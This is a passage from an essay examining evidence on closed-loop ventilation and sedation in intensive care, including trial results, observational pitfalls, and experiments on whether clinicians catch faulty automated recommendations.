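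*F* is the hardest term to deal with because it may rise if designers rely on clinicians to catch faults. Without oversight, the original machine's ten faults cause 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 harms. With oversight and a *D* of 0.6, 1.2 of those harms remain and unneeded interventions add 1.0, for a total of 2.2. Now suppose the designers leave 20 faults in the machine because they expect clinicians to catch them. The uncaught faults then cause 20 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.4 harms, and unneeded interventions bring the total to 3.4. Patients would have been better off with the original machine and no oversight. Yet the inequality now favours oversight more strongly, with 3.6 harms prevented against 1.0 caused, because it takes the extra faults as given. A fair comparison has to set oversight against the machine that the designers would have built if they could not count on anyone to step in.

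## What trials show about supervised automation compared with manual care

The large ventilation trials compared supervised automation with manual care, and the evidence on that comparison is much better than it was two years ago. None of these trials measured how many faults clinicians caught or how often they intervened unnecessarily.

### The ACTiVE trial

ACTiVE, which Botta and colleagues had planned, was the first large randomised test of INTELLiVENT-ASV. JAMA published the results as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of the start of ventilation if staff expected them to need it for at least a day. The analysis covered 602 patients on INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 on conventional ventilation.

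The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of the first 28 days that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counted as zero. The median was 16.7 days with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference of about ten hours. The odds ratio, which compares the groups across the whole range of results, was 0.91, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.77 to 1.06. Values below 1 usually favour conventional ventilation for this outcome. If they do here, the odds ratio slightly favours conventional ventilation, while the medians slightly favour INTELLiVENT-ASV. This can happen because a median describes only the middle patient, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

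The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary on a website that reviews intensive care trials, gives more of the results.

| Outcome | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days of ventilation in survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe hypoxaemia (oxygen pressure in arterial blood below 55 mmHg) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue therapies | 14.4% | 20.3% |
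| Critical ventilation zone (about 13% of patients measured) | 26.9% | 45.0% |

The summary's claim that the trial "establishes safety" is too strong. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 1.04, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.25. Given that 36.5% of the conventional group died, that interval corresponds to a range from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 7 more. ACTiVE found no sign that automation increases deaths, but this trial alone cannot rule out a difference within that range.

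The main outcome, ventilator-free days, also left little room to detect a benefit from better ventilation. The investigators planned the trial to detect an average gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days. Preventing a death typically gives a patient about 25 ventilator-free days, so 6 fewer deaths per 100 patients would have produced that gain. Without fewer deaths, the roughly 63% of patients who survived would have had to spend about 2.4 fewer days on the ventilator on average, but the typical survivor in the conventional group spent only 2.6 days on it.

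Ventilator-free days probably also varied more than the investigators expected. They assumed a standard deviation of 9 days, but at least a quarter of patients had no ventilator-free days and another quarter had more than 26. If the true standard deviation was nearer 12, the trial could reliably detect only gains of about 1.9 days or more.

### Fewer episodes of low oxygen, perhaps

The most encouraging differences are in severe hypoxaemia and rescue therapies, mainly prone positioning (turning a patient face down to improve oxygenation). The Bottom Line gives the difference in severe hypoxaemia as 4.1 percentage points, but this looks like an error, because 21.1 minus 16.0 is 5.1, which is also in the middle of the reported interval of 0.7 to 9.4.

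Neither difference remained statistically significant after the investigators adjusted for multiplicity, the number of outcomes they had tested. If a treatment does nothing and investigators test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An adjustment therefore makes each test stricter. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a result needs a P value below 0.005. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. P values calculated from the reported intervals are roughly 0.02 for severe hypoxaemia and 0.006 for rescue therapies, both above that threshold.

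These differences could still be real. INTELLiVENT-ASV can raise oxygen within half a minute, at any hour, so one would expect fewer episodes of severe hypoxaemia. The result for rescue therapies is harder to interpret, because clinicians decide whether to turn a patient face down, and they knew which ventilator mode each patient had. They may have waited longer to turn a patient whose ventilator was already adjusting the oxygen.

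Ventilation quality was clearly better with automation, but the evidence comes from a small part of the trial. Botta and colleagues planned to analyse ventilation breath by breath over an early 24-hour period, but had enough data for only about 13% of patients (roughly 156 people), who may not resemble the rest. The odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with INTELLiVENT-ASV. Much of the benefit came from less ventilation in the critical zone, the worst category, though the size of that reduction is uncertain. The Bottom Line reports a difference of 24.6 percentage points, but subtracting the percentages gives 18.1. The reported interval, 12.6 to 36.6, is centred on 24.6, so that figure may come from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors.

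This measure is also somewhat circular. The software adjusts the ventilator to keep SpO2 and EtCO2 in range, and the investigators score it partly on whether those values stayed in range. A high score means the controller works, but it can't be used to detect an oximeter that reads too high.

### Missing patients and a strong control group

ACTiVE randomised 1,514 patients but analysed 1,201. Patients who have just been put on a ventilator can rarely give consent, so the investigators enrolled them first and asked them or their relatives for written consent within 72 hours. They had to exclude patients for whom they didn't get consent, which removed 150 of the 752 assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV and 163 of the 762 assigned to conventional ventilation.

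The similar numbers are reassuring, but the two sets of excluded patients could still have differed. If 30% of those excluded from the automated group died, against 40% of those excluded from the conventional group, mortality among everyone randomised would be 35.8% with automation and 37.3% without, instead of 37.2% and 36.5%. The difference would change direction but stay small. The exclusions are therefore a weakness, but they are unlikely to hide a large effect.

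The quality of manual care probably matters more. Staff in the conventional group had to keep each breath to 6–8 ml per kg and limit airway pressure. At least three times a day, they checked whether patients were ready for a mode that let them do more of their own breathing, and whether the tube could come out. The typical breath in that group was already 6.4 ml per kg at the start of the trial. The Bottom Line describes the comparison as automation against expert care by clinicians interested enough in ventilation to join a trial of it. Matching such care is an achievement, but care this good left few mistakes for automation to prevent.

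A less well-staffed hospital might gain more, as the same summary suggests, because its manual care would be worse. But its supervision of the automation would probably be worse too. Staff in the ACTiVE units seem to have already used INTELLiVENT-ASV, since some patients in both groups were on it before randomisation. ACTiVE can't show whether worse manual care or worse supervision would matter more in a hospital with few nurses and no experience of the mode.

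The trial also excluded people whose pulse oximetry was unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide or sickle cell disease, and people with a body mass index above 40, certain lung diseases or muscle-weakening conditions. These exclusions were sensible because the machine depends on its oximeter, but they left ACTiVE with fewer patients whose sensor was likely to give the software wrong readings. Clinicians might contribute most in those cases.

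### Earlier trials looked better for automation

The trials before ACTiVE had suggested a clear benefit. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 randomised trials with 5,052 participants, nearly all adults. In the 51 trials that reported the duration of ventilation, it was 24% shorter with automation (confidence interval 18% to 30%; a difference of −0.28 in log hours). A summary from NEJM Clinician gives the reduction for adults as 1.7 days.

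Patients on automated systems were also less likely to need the tube put back (risk ratio 0.73) or to have a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for longer-term ventilation (0.75). Deaths hardly differed between the groups (0.94, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.07).

The ACTiVE results do not fit well with the 24% reduction in ventilation time. A reduction of that size would have saved the typical survivor, who was ventilated for 2.6 days, about 15 hours. Instead, survivors on INTELLiVENT-ASV spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator (interval roughly zero to 1.4 days).

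One likely reason is that Rose and colleagues included comparisons with ordinary care as well as with protocols. If staff in ordinary care are slow to notice that a patient can breathe alone, a machine that checks all day will save much more time there than where a protocol makes staff check every few hours. In its summary of ACTiVE, NEJM Clinician also points out that most of the earlier studies were small or took place in units where practice varied. The 51 trials averaged 77 participants. They also tested 11 different systems, and their results varied far more than chance would explain, so the 24% is an average over quite different situations.

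The 2024 systematic review by Goossen and colleagues was more cautious. According to The Bottom Line, it concluded that closed-loop systems chose correct ventilator settings at least as well as intensive care staff did, but that the studies were too small to show whether patients benefited. The review also found that the trials seldom reported adverse events. Small studies are often adequate for ventilator settings, which can be measured thousands of times in one patient, but studies of mortality need many more patients because each patient provides only one outcome.

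PROMIZING (2025) tested a different kind of automation, proportional assist ventilation. The ventilator estimates how hard the patient is working at each breath and supplies a share of that work, so a stronger effort gets more help. The trial compared it with pressure support, which gives every breath the same set pressure. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond equipoise* that the two did not differ in the time it took to get patients off the ventilator. PROMIZING is weaker evidence about closed-loop control because proportional assist automates much less of a clinician's job than INTELLiVENT-ASV does, but it is a second large trial in which automation did about as well as a good manual method.

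### Sedation: better control in very small trials

The best evidence on automated sedation in intensive care comes from a trial at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, published in 2013. The investigators randomised 31 patients who had organ failure after major surgery and needed deep sedation, and analysed 29. In one group, a controller adjusted propofol and remifentanil to hold BIS between 40 and 60. In the other, nurses and physicians followed a written algorithm to aim for the same range.

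BIS was in range for 77% of the time with the controller and 36% without it. Patients in the automated group received about half as much propofol, and staff were more often able to reduce or stop these patients' blood-pressure drugs. The controller also changed the doses far more frequently than nurses could, which probably explains a good part of its advantage.

These differences are large, but sedation lasted less than a day in most patients, and the trial was far too small to compare deaths or time on the ventilator. More than 90% of patients in both groups had at least one episode of burst suppression, in which the brain's electrical activity goes nearly flat for short periods, a possible sign of too much sedative. The controller did not reduce the time patients spent in that state. Although it kept the measure it controlled in range much better, nurses' ratings of sedation depth did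 not differ significantly between the groups.

Two patients in this trial show what a clinician can add. One, in the automated group, began to shiver, which falsely raised the BIS reading to around 70 until staff gave a muscle relaxant. The other, in the manual group, had a high BIS because of a seizure with no outward signs, which needed a barbiturate. A controller limited to propofol and remifentanil could not identify the cause of a high reading. Clinicians could override the controller at any time, but the investigators didn't report how often this happened, and two cases can't establish a rate.

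The newer Chilean trial of a propofol prototype will not settle much either. The registry entry on Syfrah, last updated in November 2025, has no results and lists the main outcome as the rate at which patients receive propofol in the fifth hour. Every patient gets both usual care and the prototype, so each serves as their own comparison, which is efficient in a small trial. However, propofol from one period can affect the next, and the periods are too short to show whether patients leave intensive care sooner. A lower dose is also only an improvement if the patient stays adequately sedated, which is a secondary outcome.

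### Several loops at once

The best-known randomised trial of multi-target control comes from the operating room. Joosten and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, studied 90 patients aged 60 or over having non-cardiac surgery. In one group, three independent controllers adjusted the anaesthetic and painkiller, the fluids and the ventilation, while anaesthetists adjusted them by hand in the other. A week later, the change in score on a 30-point test of memory and thinking was one point better in the automated group. Those patients also spent less time with a BIS below 40.

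Several control loops can run together in one patient for the length of an operation, with an anaesthetist in the room. Much of this does not carry over to intensive care, where staff are not always at the bedside and most patients need lighter sedation. Surgical patients often receive muscle relaxants and make no effort to breathe, so a change in propofol can't weaken their breathing and trigger a ventilator response, as it could in intensive care. An operation also ends too soon for a slowly developing pneumonia to affect the controllers.

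No randomised trial appears to have combined closed-loop sedation with closed-loop ventilation in intensive care patients. The experiment by Klingert and colleagues in three pigs ran for much longer than an operation, but the animals were healthy. For now, the case for running both loops at once in a critically ill person depends on combining results from trials of single loops, which can't detect harm from interactions between them.

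### When patients merely resemble the algorithm

Randomised trials are slow, and hospitals hold records on many ventilated patients, so researchers also try to judge algorithms from those records. VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings using offline reinforcement learning. This method searches records of past care for treatment choices linked to good outcomes, without trying them on anyone. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues, who developed VentPilot, tested it. They used records of 3,002 adults to build the system, 283 from a Seoul hospital for a first check and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic in the United States for a second.

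In Seoul, patients averaged 5.0 extra ventilator-free days when their settings were closer to what VentPilot would have recommended, and at the Mayo Clinic the difference was 3.1 days. Both differences are at least double the 1.5 days that the ACTiVE investigators had hoped to detect. But clinicians had chosen these patients' settings without VentPilot's advice.

An invented example shows how that can mislead. Of 200 patients, 100 are fairly well and have 24 ventilator-free days each, while the other 100 are very ill and have 10 each. The choice of settings does not affect any patient's outcome. Clinicians agree with the algorithm for 80 of the fairly well patients, whose care is straightforward, but for only 30 of the very ill ones.

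| | Fairly well | Very ill | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care agreed with the algorithm | 80 | 30 | 20.2 |
| Care differed from the algorithm | 20 | 70 | 13.1 |

In this example, agreement with the algorithm is associated with seven extra days, even though following it would help nobody. Lee and colleagues weighted their comparison to allow for differences between patients, and weighting would remove all seven days here if the records showed who was very ill. Weighting can't correct for anything the records omit. A nurse may have changed a setting because the patient looked exhausted, and the database may contain only the setting.

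Weighting can also reduce the information a sample provides. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review about heart-support devices, recommends reporting the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 90 patients each have a weight of 0.1 and ten each have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only about 12. The review also recommends that an algorithm give no advice where clinicians have rarely done anything similar, since the records then contain almost no evidence about what would happen. It presents these as general principles that researchers have not yet tested for heart support.

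The developers of IntelliLung, the advisory system described earlier, plan to measure in their next study how often its recommendations match what clinicians at four European units choose. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the study's protocol, states that a match does not show that a recommendation is correct. The same applies to VentPilot, whose developers also call for further clinical evaluation. VentPilot may well be useful, but showing this would require a trial that gives its advice to some clinicians and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes.

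### The clinicians were in both groups

ACTiVE doesn't have VentPilot's problem, because random assignment made very ill patients about equally likely to end up in either group. But like the oxygen-control trials in Mól and colleagues' review, it measured the combined effect of the machine and its supervisors.

Let *R* be the percentage of patients who would have died if INTELLiVENT-ASV had run without anyone supervising it, and *s* the number of percentage points by which supervision lowered that figure. ACTiVE measured

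*R* − *s* = 37.2.

The equation *R* − *s* = 37.2 has two unknowns. If *R* was 45, supervision prevented nearly 8 deaths per 100 patients. If *R* was 37.2, supervision made no difference, and if *R* was 36, it caused slightly more deaths than it prevented. Comparing 37.2% with the conventional group's 36.5% doesn't reveal either value, because no patient in that group was assigned to the automated mode. A trial ten times as large would measure *R* − *s* more precisely but still couldn't separate *R* from *s*.

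The published figures show little of what the supervisors did. Patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their hours in the assigned mode. Over three days of ventilation, the other 4% is about three hours. A nurse may have changed the mode to rescue a patient from a bad setting, but some changes may have been for a trip to the scanner or because a doctor preferred manual control. The percentage also leaves out changes made within automatic mode, such as a new SpO2 target after a blood sample.

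Clinicians also affected the main outcome by deciding when the tube came out. If the software finds at 2 am that a patient can breathe alone but the next check is at 8 am, the patient stays on the ventilator for six more hours, however good the software is. With checks every eight hours, the average wait would be four hours. Staff could act sooner on the ventilator's message, but if they usually waited for the next check, their routine would have made the two groups' results more alike.

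ACTiVE therefore supports using INTELLiVENT-ASV with the level of supervision it had in the trial. A unit similar to the seven in the trial could switch to it without expecting a large change in deaths or time on the ventilator, and might see fewer episodes of severe hypoxaemia. The trial did not test the ventilator with less supervision, so it provides no evidence for or against that.

### Nobody measured the work

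Manufacturers also promise that automation will save staff time, but neither ACTiVE nor PROMIZING tested this. Schultz and colleagues call both trials missed opportunities. Four of these five researchers also worked on ACTiVE, so they are partly criticising their own trial. They argue that many intensive care units are short of staff rather than ventilators, and that some have closed beds since the COVID-19 pandemic while equipment went unused. For a hospital that is turning patients away, two ways of ventilating patients are not equivalent if one takes twice as much nursing time, even if both lead to the same number of deaths.

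They say automation could reduce work, add to it through training and checking, or move it from one person to another. They want future trials to make the burden on caregivers a main outcome, and suggest counting "caregiver-viable days", on which staff and systems can safely deliver care. They admit that such measures need more development. Timing how long a nurse spends at the ventilator, for example, doesn't measure how much the nurse worries about it while at the next bed.

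Some smaller studies offer partial evidence that automation reduces staff workload. Mól and colleagues' review of oxygen controllers found that staff probably had less work. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* reports a randomised trial of 24 patients with ARDS. Staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 17 without it. If each adjustment took two minutes, which is a guess, the machine saved half an hour per patient over two days. That is useful, but it wouldn't let a unit manage with many fewer nurses.

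Counting manual adjustments also leaves out the work of supervising. When the ventilator controls the oxygen, nurses make fewer adjustments whether they spend the time saved checking what the ventilator has done or stop looking at it.

At least one new trial will measure how demanding clinicians find the work. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS* is the protocol for a trial of software that gives staff feedback on ventilation. After 72 hours, clinicians will complete a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Only the group that gets the software will include this questionnaire, so the investigators won't know whether the software made the work feel easier or harder.

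Workload matters for safety as well as cost, because how a hospital uses any saved time affects how well its staff supervise the machine. Schultz and colleagues describe the hope that automation will let clinicians "manage more patients safely". If a nurse with two ventilated patients takes on a third because the machines need fewer adjustments, each patient has a third of the nurse's attention instead of half. ACTiVE tested INTELLiVENT-ASV at the staffing levels of its seven units, so a hospital that used the machine to give each nurse more patients could not assume it would get the same results.

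## Whether clinicians notice and correct an automated system that is wrong

The ventilation trials could not separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the people watching it. Researchers can test oversight more directly by making a system fail on purpose and seeing who notices. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with students and pilots at simulators, and medical researchers have more recently tried it with doctors and nurses. Clinicians caught more than four in five errors in some of these experiments and only about one in five in others. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they had to notice.

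### Four ways to miss a fault

In automation bias, a person has the information needed to spot an error but defers to the machine. A review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A doctor would make an error of commission by accepting advice to lower PEEP while looking at an X-ray that shows collapsed lung. A nurse would make an error of omission by seeing that a patient looks grey but sending no blood sample because the ventilator has not sounded an alarm.

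Complacency makes clinicians check an automated system less often. A complacent nurse would recognise at once that an FiO2 of 0.80 is worrying, but hasn't looked at the setting for hours. Some reduction in checking is sensible when the machine is nearly always right, because checking takes time away from other patients. It becomes a problem when staff check less often than the risk warrants, and they rarely have a good way of knowing the risk.

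A clinician can also check the display regularly and still lose situational awareness. Suppose a nurse reads a minute volume of 9 litres without knowing that it was 7 litres four hours ago, or that the ventilator has since switched from following EtCO2 to following the patient's own breathing. Someone who had made each adjustment by hand would know what the reading means, but this nurse doesn't.

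Skill loss can make clinicians worse at correcting a fault even when they have noticed and understood it. After a year of automatic weaning, a nurse might return a patient to manual control and misjudge how far to lower the pressure support. Skills fade over months, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect this loss.

All four can lead to the same late rescue, but they need different remedies. For example, a better trend display could help the nurse who misunderstood the minute volume, but would not help the one who never looked.

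### Watching automation that seldom fails

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers did three jobs at once on a simplified flight simulator. They steered by hand, managed fuel by hand, and supervised an automatic system that corrected engine gauges when they went out of range. When the system missed a fault, the volunteers had to notice and correct it themselves. For some volunteers, the system caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 gauge faults throughout, while for others it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

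Volunteers whose automation was consistent noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation kept changing. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught most of the faults even when the automation was consistent. So volunteers could see the faults, but in the first experiment they had been giving their attention to the other two jobs.

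A nurse with two patients, medicines to prepare and relatives to talk to is much more like the volunteers with three jobs. A commercial ventilator is also more like the consistent automation, because any manufacturer would try to fix a product whose reliability changed every ten minutes.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely once automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to select actions. Ventilators that adjust FiO2 by themselves and software that recommends a new FiO2 are both well past that point.

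Automation can still reduce harm overall even if clinicians perform worse when it fails. If a machine prevents four harms per 1,000 patient-days and slower rescues add one, the net result is three fewer harms. But the finding that clinicians perform worse during failures does undermine the common assumption that staff who coped well with a problem under manual care will cope equally well when it arises under automation.

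### From the simulator to the bedside

The percentages from 1993 should not be applied to nurses. The volunteers weren't professionals, no lives were at risk, and even the better automation missed a fault about every five minutes, far more often than real faults occur. If a dangerous fault with no alarm occurs once in 1,000 patient-days, a nurse who works 150 twelve-hour shifts a year with two patients covers 150 patient-days and would meet such a fault about once in seven years. People generally get worse at detecting events as those events become rarer, so in this respect the laboratory results may overstate how well nurses detect faults.

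Other differences favour the nurse, who can see and touch the patient, whereas the volunteers had only the gauges. Nurses also hand over at the end of each shift, and an incoming nurse who hasn't watched the settings rise gradually may be surprised by an FiO2 of 0.65. These differences help little when the patient is deeply sedated and the only sign of a problem is a number on a screen.

Pilots regularly practise handling failures in simulators, which few nurses do for ventilator automation, but pilots' skills can still fade. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If nurses are similar, they will still know how to set FiO2 after a year of automatic control, but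 may be slower to work out why a patient needs so much oxygen.

Medicine has little evidence of its own on whether clinicians lose skills when they rely on automation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that the studies it covered seldom mentioned skill loss and had not evaluated it systematically over time. The most suggestive result comes from a 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI assistance. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, one physician had a similar worry about patients, fearing that people with automatic insulin pumps would forget how to manage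 without them.

### Intensive care doctors and unsafe advice

The most relevant clinical experiment took place in a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care physicians to each treat six patients with sepsis, in which infection damages the organs. The physicians examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed them doses that supposedly came from an AI system.

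The researchers had in fact made up the recommendations, and two of the six that each physician received were unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme doses, such as a large increase in norepinephrine for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians could revise their own doses and ask for a senior opinion. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. This makes the experiment closer to supervised automation than most studies of AI advice are.

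Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion and did not stop the recommendation. Counting those requests as rejections is generous, because physicians wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice. The proportion rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so the advice prompted some of the requests, but physicians would have made others anyway.

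Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half of the physicians, who looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. The extra looks went to the recommendation itself, and the physicians did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more than they did after safe advice. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), found no clear increase in attention to the four on-screen explanations either. The physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but 19 physicians were too few to tell whether that difference was real.

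Physicians probably recognised an unsafe dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, so they had little need to investigate. They were also fairly hard to persuade. In one of the two unsafe cases, an experimenter playing the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind, and only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch. Festor and colleagues told the physicians that nobody had yet evaluated the system on new patients, which would make most people wary. A third of the advice was unsafe, the unsafe doses were extreme, and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" could make the stopping rate look too high. I expect the rate would be lower for a tired doctor at 4 am using a system that had been right all month.

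Radiologists did far worse in an experiment that first gave them reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Scoring a mammogram is also a finer judgement than deciding whether to give a large dose of norepinephrine to someone with high blood pressure.

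Nurses may be no less susceptible to wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, a group made up mostly of nurses judged AI advice on short written cases. They reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied fairly little on AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that wrong advice still made participants less accurate than they were without help.

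### An insulin aid that was never wrong

Two other simulations often come up in this debate, but neither tested whether clinicians catch errors. *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways for critical care nurses to adjust insulin. Usually, a nurse looks up the patient's blood sugar readings, calculates how fast the level is changing, finds the new dose in two tables and programs the pump. In the other method, advisory software did the looking up and the arithmetic, and the nurse accepted or changed the result.

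Twenty nurses each completed six scenarios by hand and six with the software. They made 20 dose errors in the 120 manual scenarios and none in the 120 with the software, which also saved them 29 seconds per scenario. Six of the errors changed the dose in the wrong direction. These results are impressive for a job that is largely arithmetic, and the nurses knew that researchers were measuring their performance.

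But the software gave the correct dose in every scenario, so the nurses had no wrong doses to catch. The study also counted a dose as correct if it matched the protocol. If a blood sugar meter had read too high, the software would have calculated too much insulin, and a nurse who accepted that dose would have been counted as correct. Rosen and colleagues suggest that software like this could make the usual double check by a second nurse unnecessary, but the experiment supports this only for arithmetic errors. Some of the nurses were uneasy about losing the second nurse, and some worried that the software would make clinicians lazy, erode their skills or leave them less aware of changes in a patient's condition. The study was not designed to test these worries.

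### A fluid controller that nobody knew about

*Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* (Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) tested a controller that gives fluid to patients who are bleeding. Twenty anaesthesiologists managed a computer-simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. On its own, the controller started fluid about five and a half minutes earlier than they did and kept the heart's output higher, at 5.9 litres a minute compared with 5.2.

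A week later the anaesthesiologists repeated the case. This time the controller secretly gave the fluid, and the simulator ignored whatever fluid they ordered. The patient did about as well as with the controller alone. This did not test supervised automation, because the anaesthesiologists did not know the controller was running.

The paper's strongest argument for supervision is a hypothetical case. If a patient bled slowly and steadily, the controller would keep replacing the lost volume with clear fluid until the patient died of anaemia. Suppose someone with five litres of blood loses 250 ml an hour, and the controller replaces it exactly. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, starts at 13 grams per decilitre. After *L* litres of bleeding it is

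13 × e^(−*L*/5).

Haemoglobin reaches 7 g/dL, a common threshold for giving blood, after a little over 12 hours. The circulating blood volume, which the controller is designed to maintain, has not changed in that time. Rinehart and colleagues expect a supervising physician to recognise the need for blood, and they say that nobody would use such a system without direct supervision. That is reasonable, but they did not test whether the physician would notice.

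### One bad recommendation and a slow fault

The sepsis experiment shows that intensive care doctors can often recognise a dangerous dose when someone shows it to them and asks what they think. A nurse supervising a ventilator overnight has a harder job, because nobody asks for a judgement at a particular moment and the nurse hasn't just worked out what the setting should be. In the earlier pneumonia example, the danger was in the whole series of changes, but the rise in FiO2 from 0.35 to 0.40 in the first two hours would not alarm anyone.

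A slow fault gives staff many chances to notice it, but repeated checks may add little because they are probably not independent. If they were, a nurse with a 20% chance of spotting the problem at each hourly check would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of spotting it within six checks. At 83% per check, two checks would catch 97% of faults. But a nurse who accepted an SpO2 of 94% at midnight because the display looked normal will probably accept it at 1 am for the same reason. If the oximeter reads too high, looking at it again won't reveal the error, though a blood sample could.

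Good performance on single recommendations therefore doesn't show that clinicians would notice a slow fault. To test that, researchers could have nurses look after two simulated patients for a full shift, with a ventilator that works perfectly for hours before its oximeter begins to read high. None of the experiments described here ran such a test with a ventilator or a sedation pump.

A study of slow faults would need many nurses and shifts, because each nurse could face only one surprise fault before starting to look for the next. If 10 of 20 nurses noticed the fault, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 27% to 73%. Festor and colleagues got 76 unsafe trials from 38 physicians in under an hour each. Matching that number with slow faults would take 76 nurses and 76 shifts.

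### When clinicians override a machine that is right

Physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Whether the harm from those stops outweighs the benefit of stopping unsafe recommendations depends on how often the system is wrong. The table applies the stopping rates from the sepsis experiment to 1,000 recommendations.

| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Share of stops that were right |
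|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the experiment | 277 | 193 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 83 | 261 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 287 | 3% |

If one recommendation in 100 is unsafe, physicians stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Oversight then lowers harm only if letting an unsafe recommendation through is more than 35 times as likely to hurt the patient as stopping a safe one. That may well be true for the extreme doses in the experiment, since a physician who stops a safe dose usually gives a slightly different one. It is less obvious for a ventilator, because stopping automatic control might leave the patient on manual settings for the rest of the night.

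The last row is not a forecast, because doctors who found that 99 recommendations in 100 were safe would stop fewer of the safe ones and would probably let more unsafe ones through. Anything that makes clinicians more suspicious is likely to make them stop more recommendations, both safe and unsafe, so an experiment that reports only how many errors they catch omits how many safe recommendations they stop.

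There is little evidence about how clinicians override real closed-loop devices. Clinicians in the study by Arnal and colleagues seem to have had good reasons for switching automatic controls off, but the published ACTiVE figures don't include reasons for changes of mode. Neither study shows whether switching to manual control helped the patients. Comparing these patients with those whose machines stayed on automatic wouldn't show this either, because clinicians are more likely to intervene when someone is very ill.

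A high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial in hospital patients with diabetes in which physicians widely accepted the software's doses, and blood sugar control was no worse than with specialists. If nearly all the doses were right, the physicians were right to accept them, so their acceptance reveals little about what they would have done with a bad one. Hospitals could learn more by asking two clinicians who don't know how the patient fared to review each override, using the ventilator's log and the next blood sample.

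### Training, displays and manual practice

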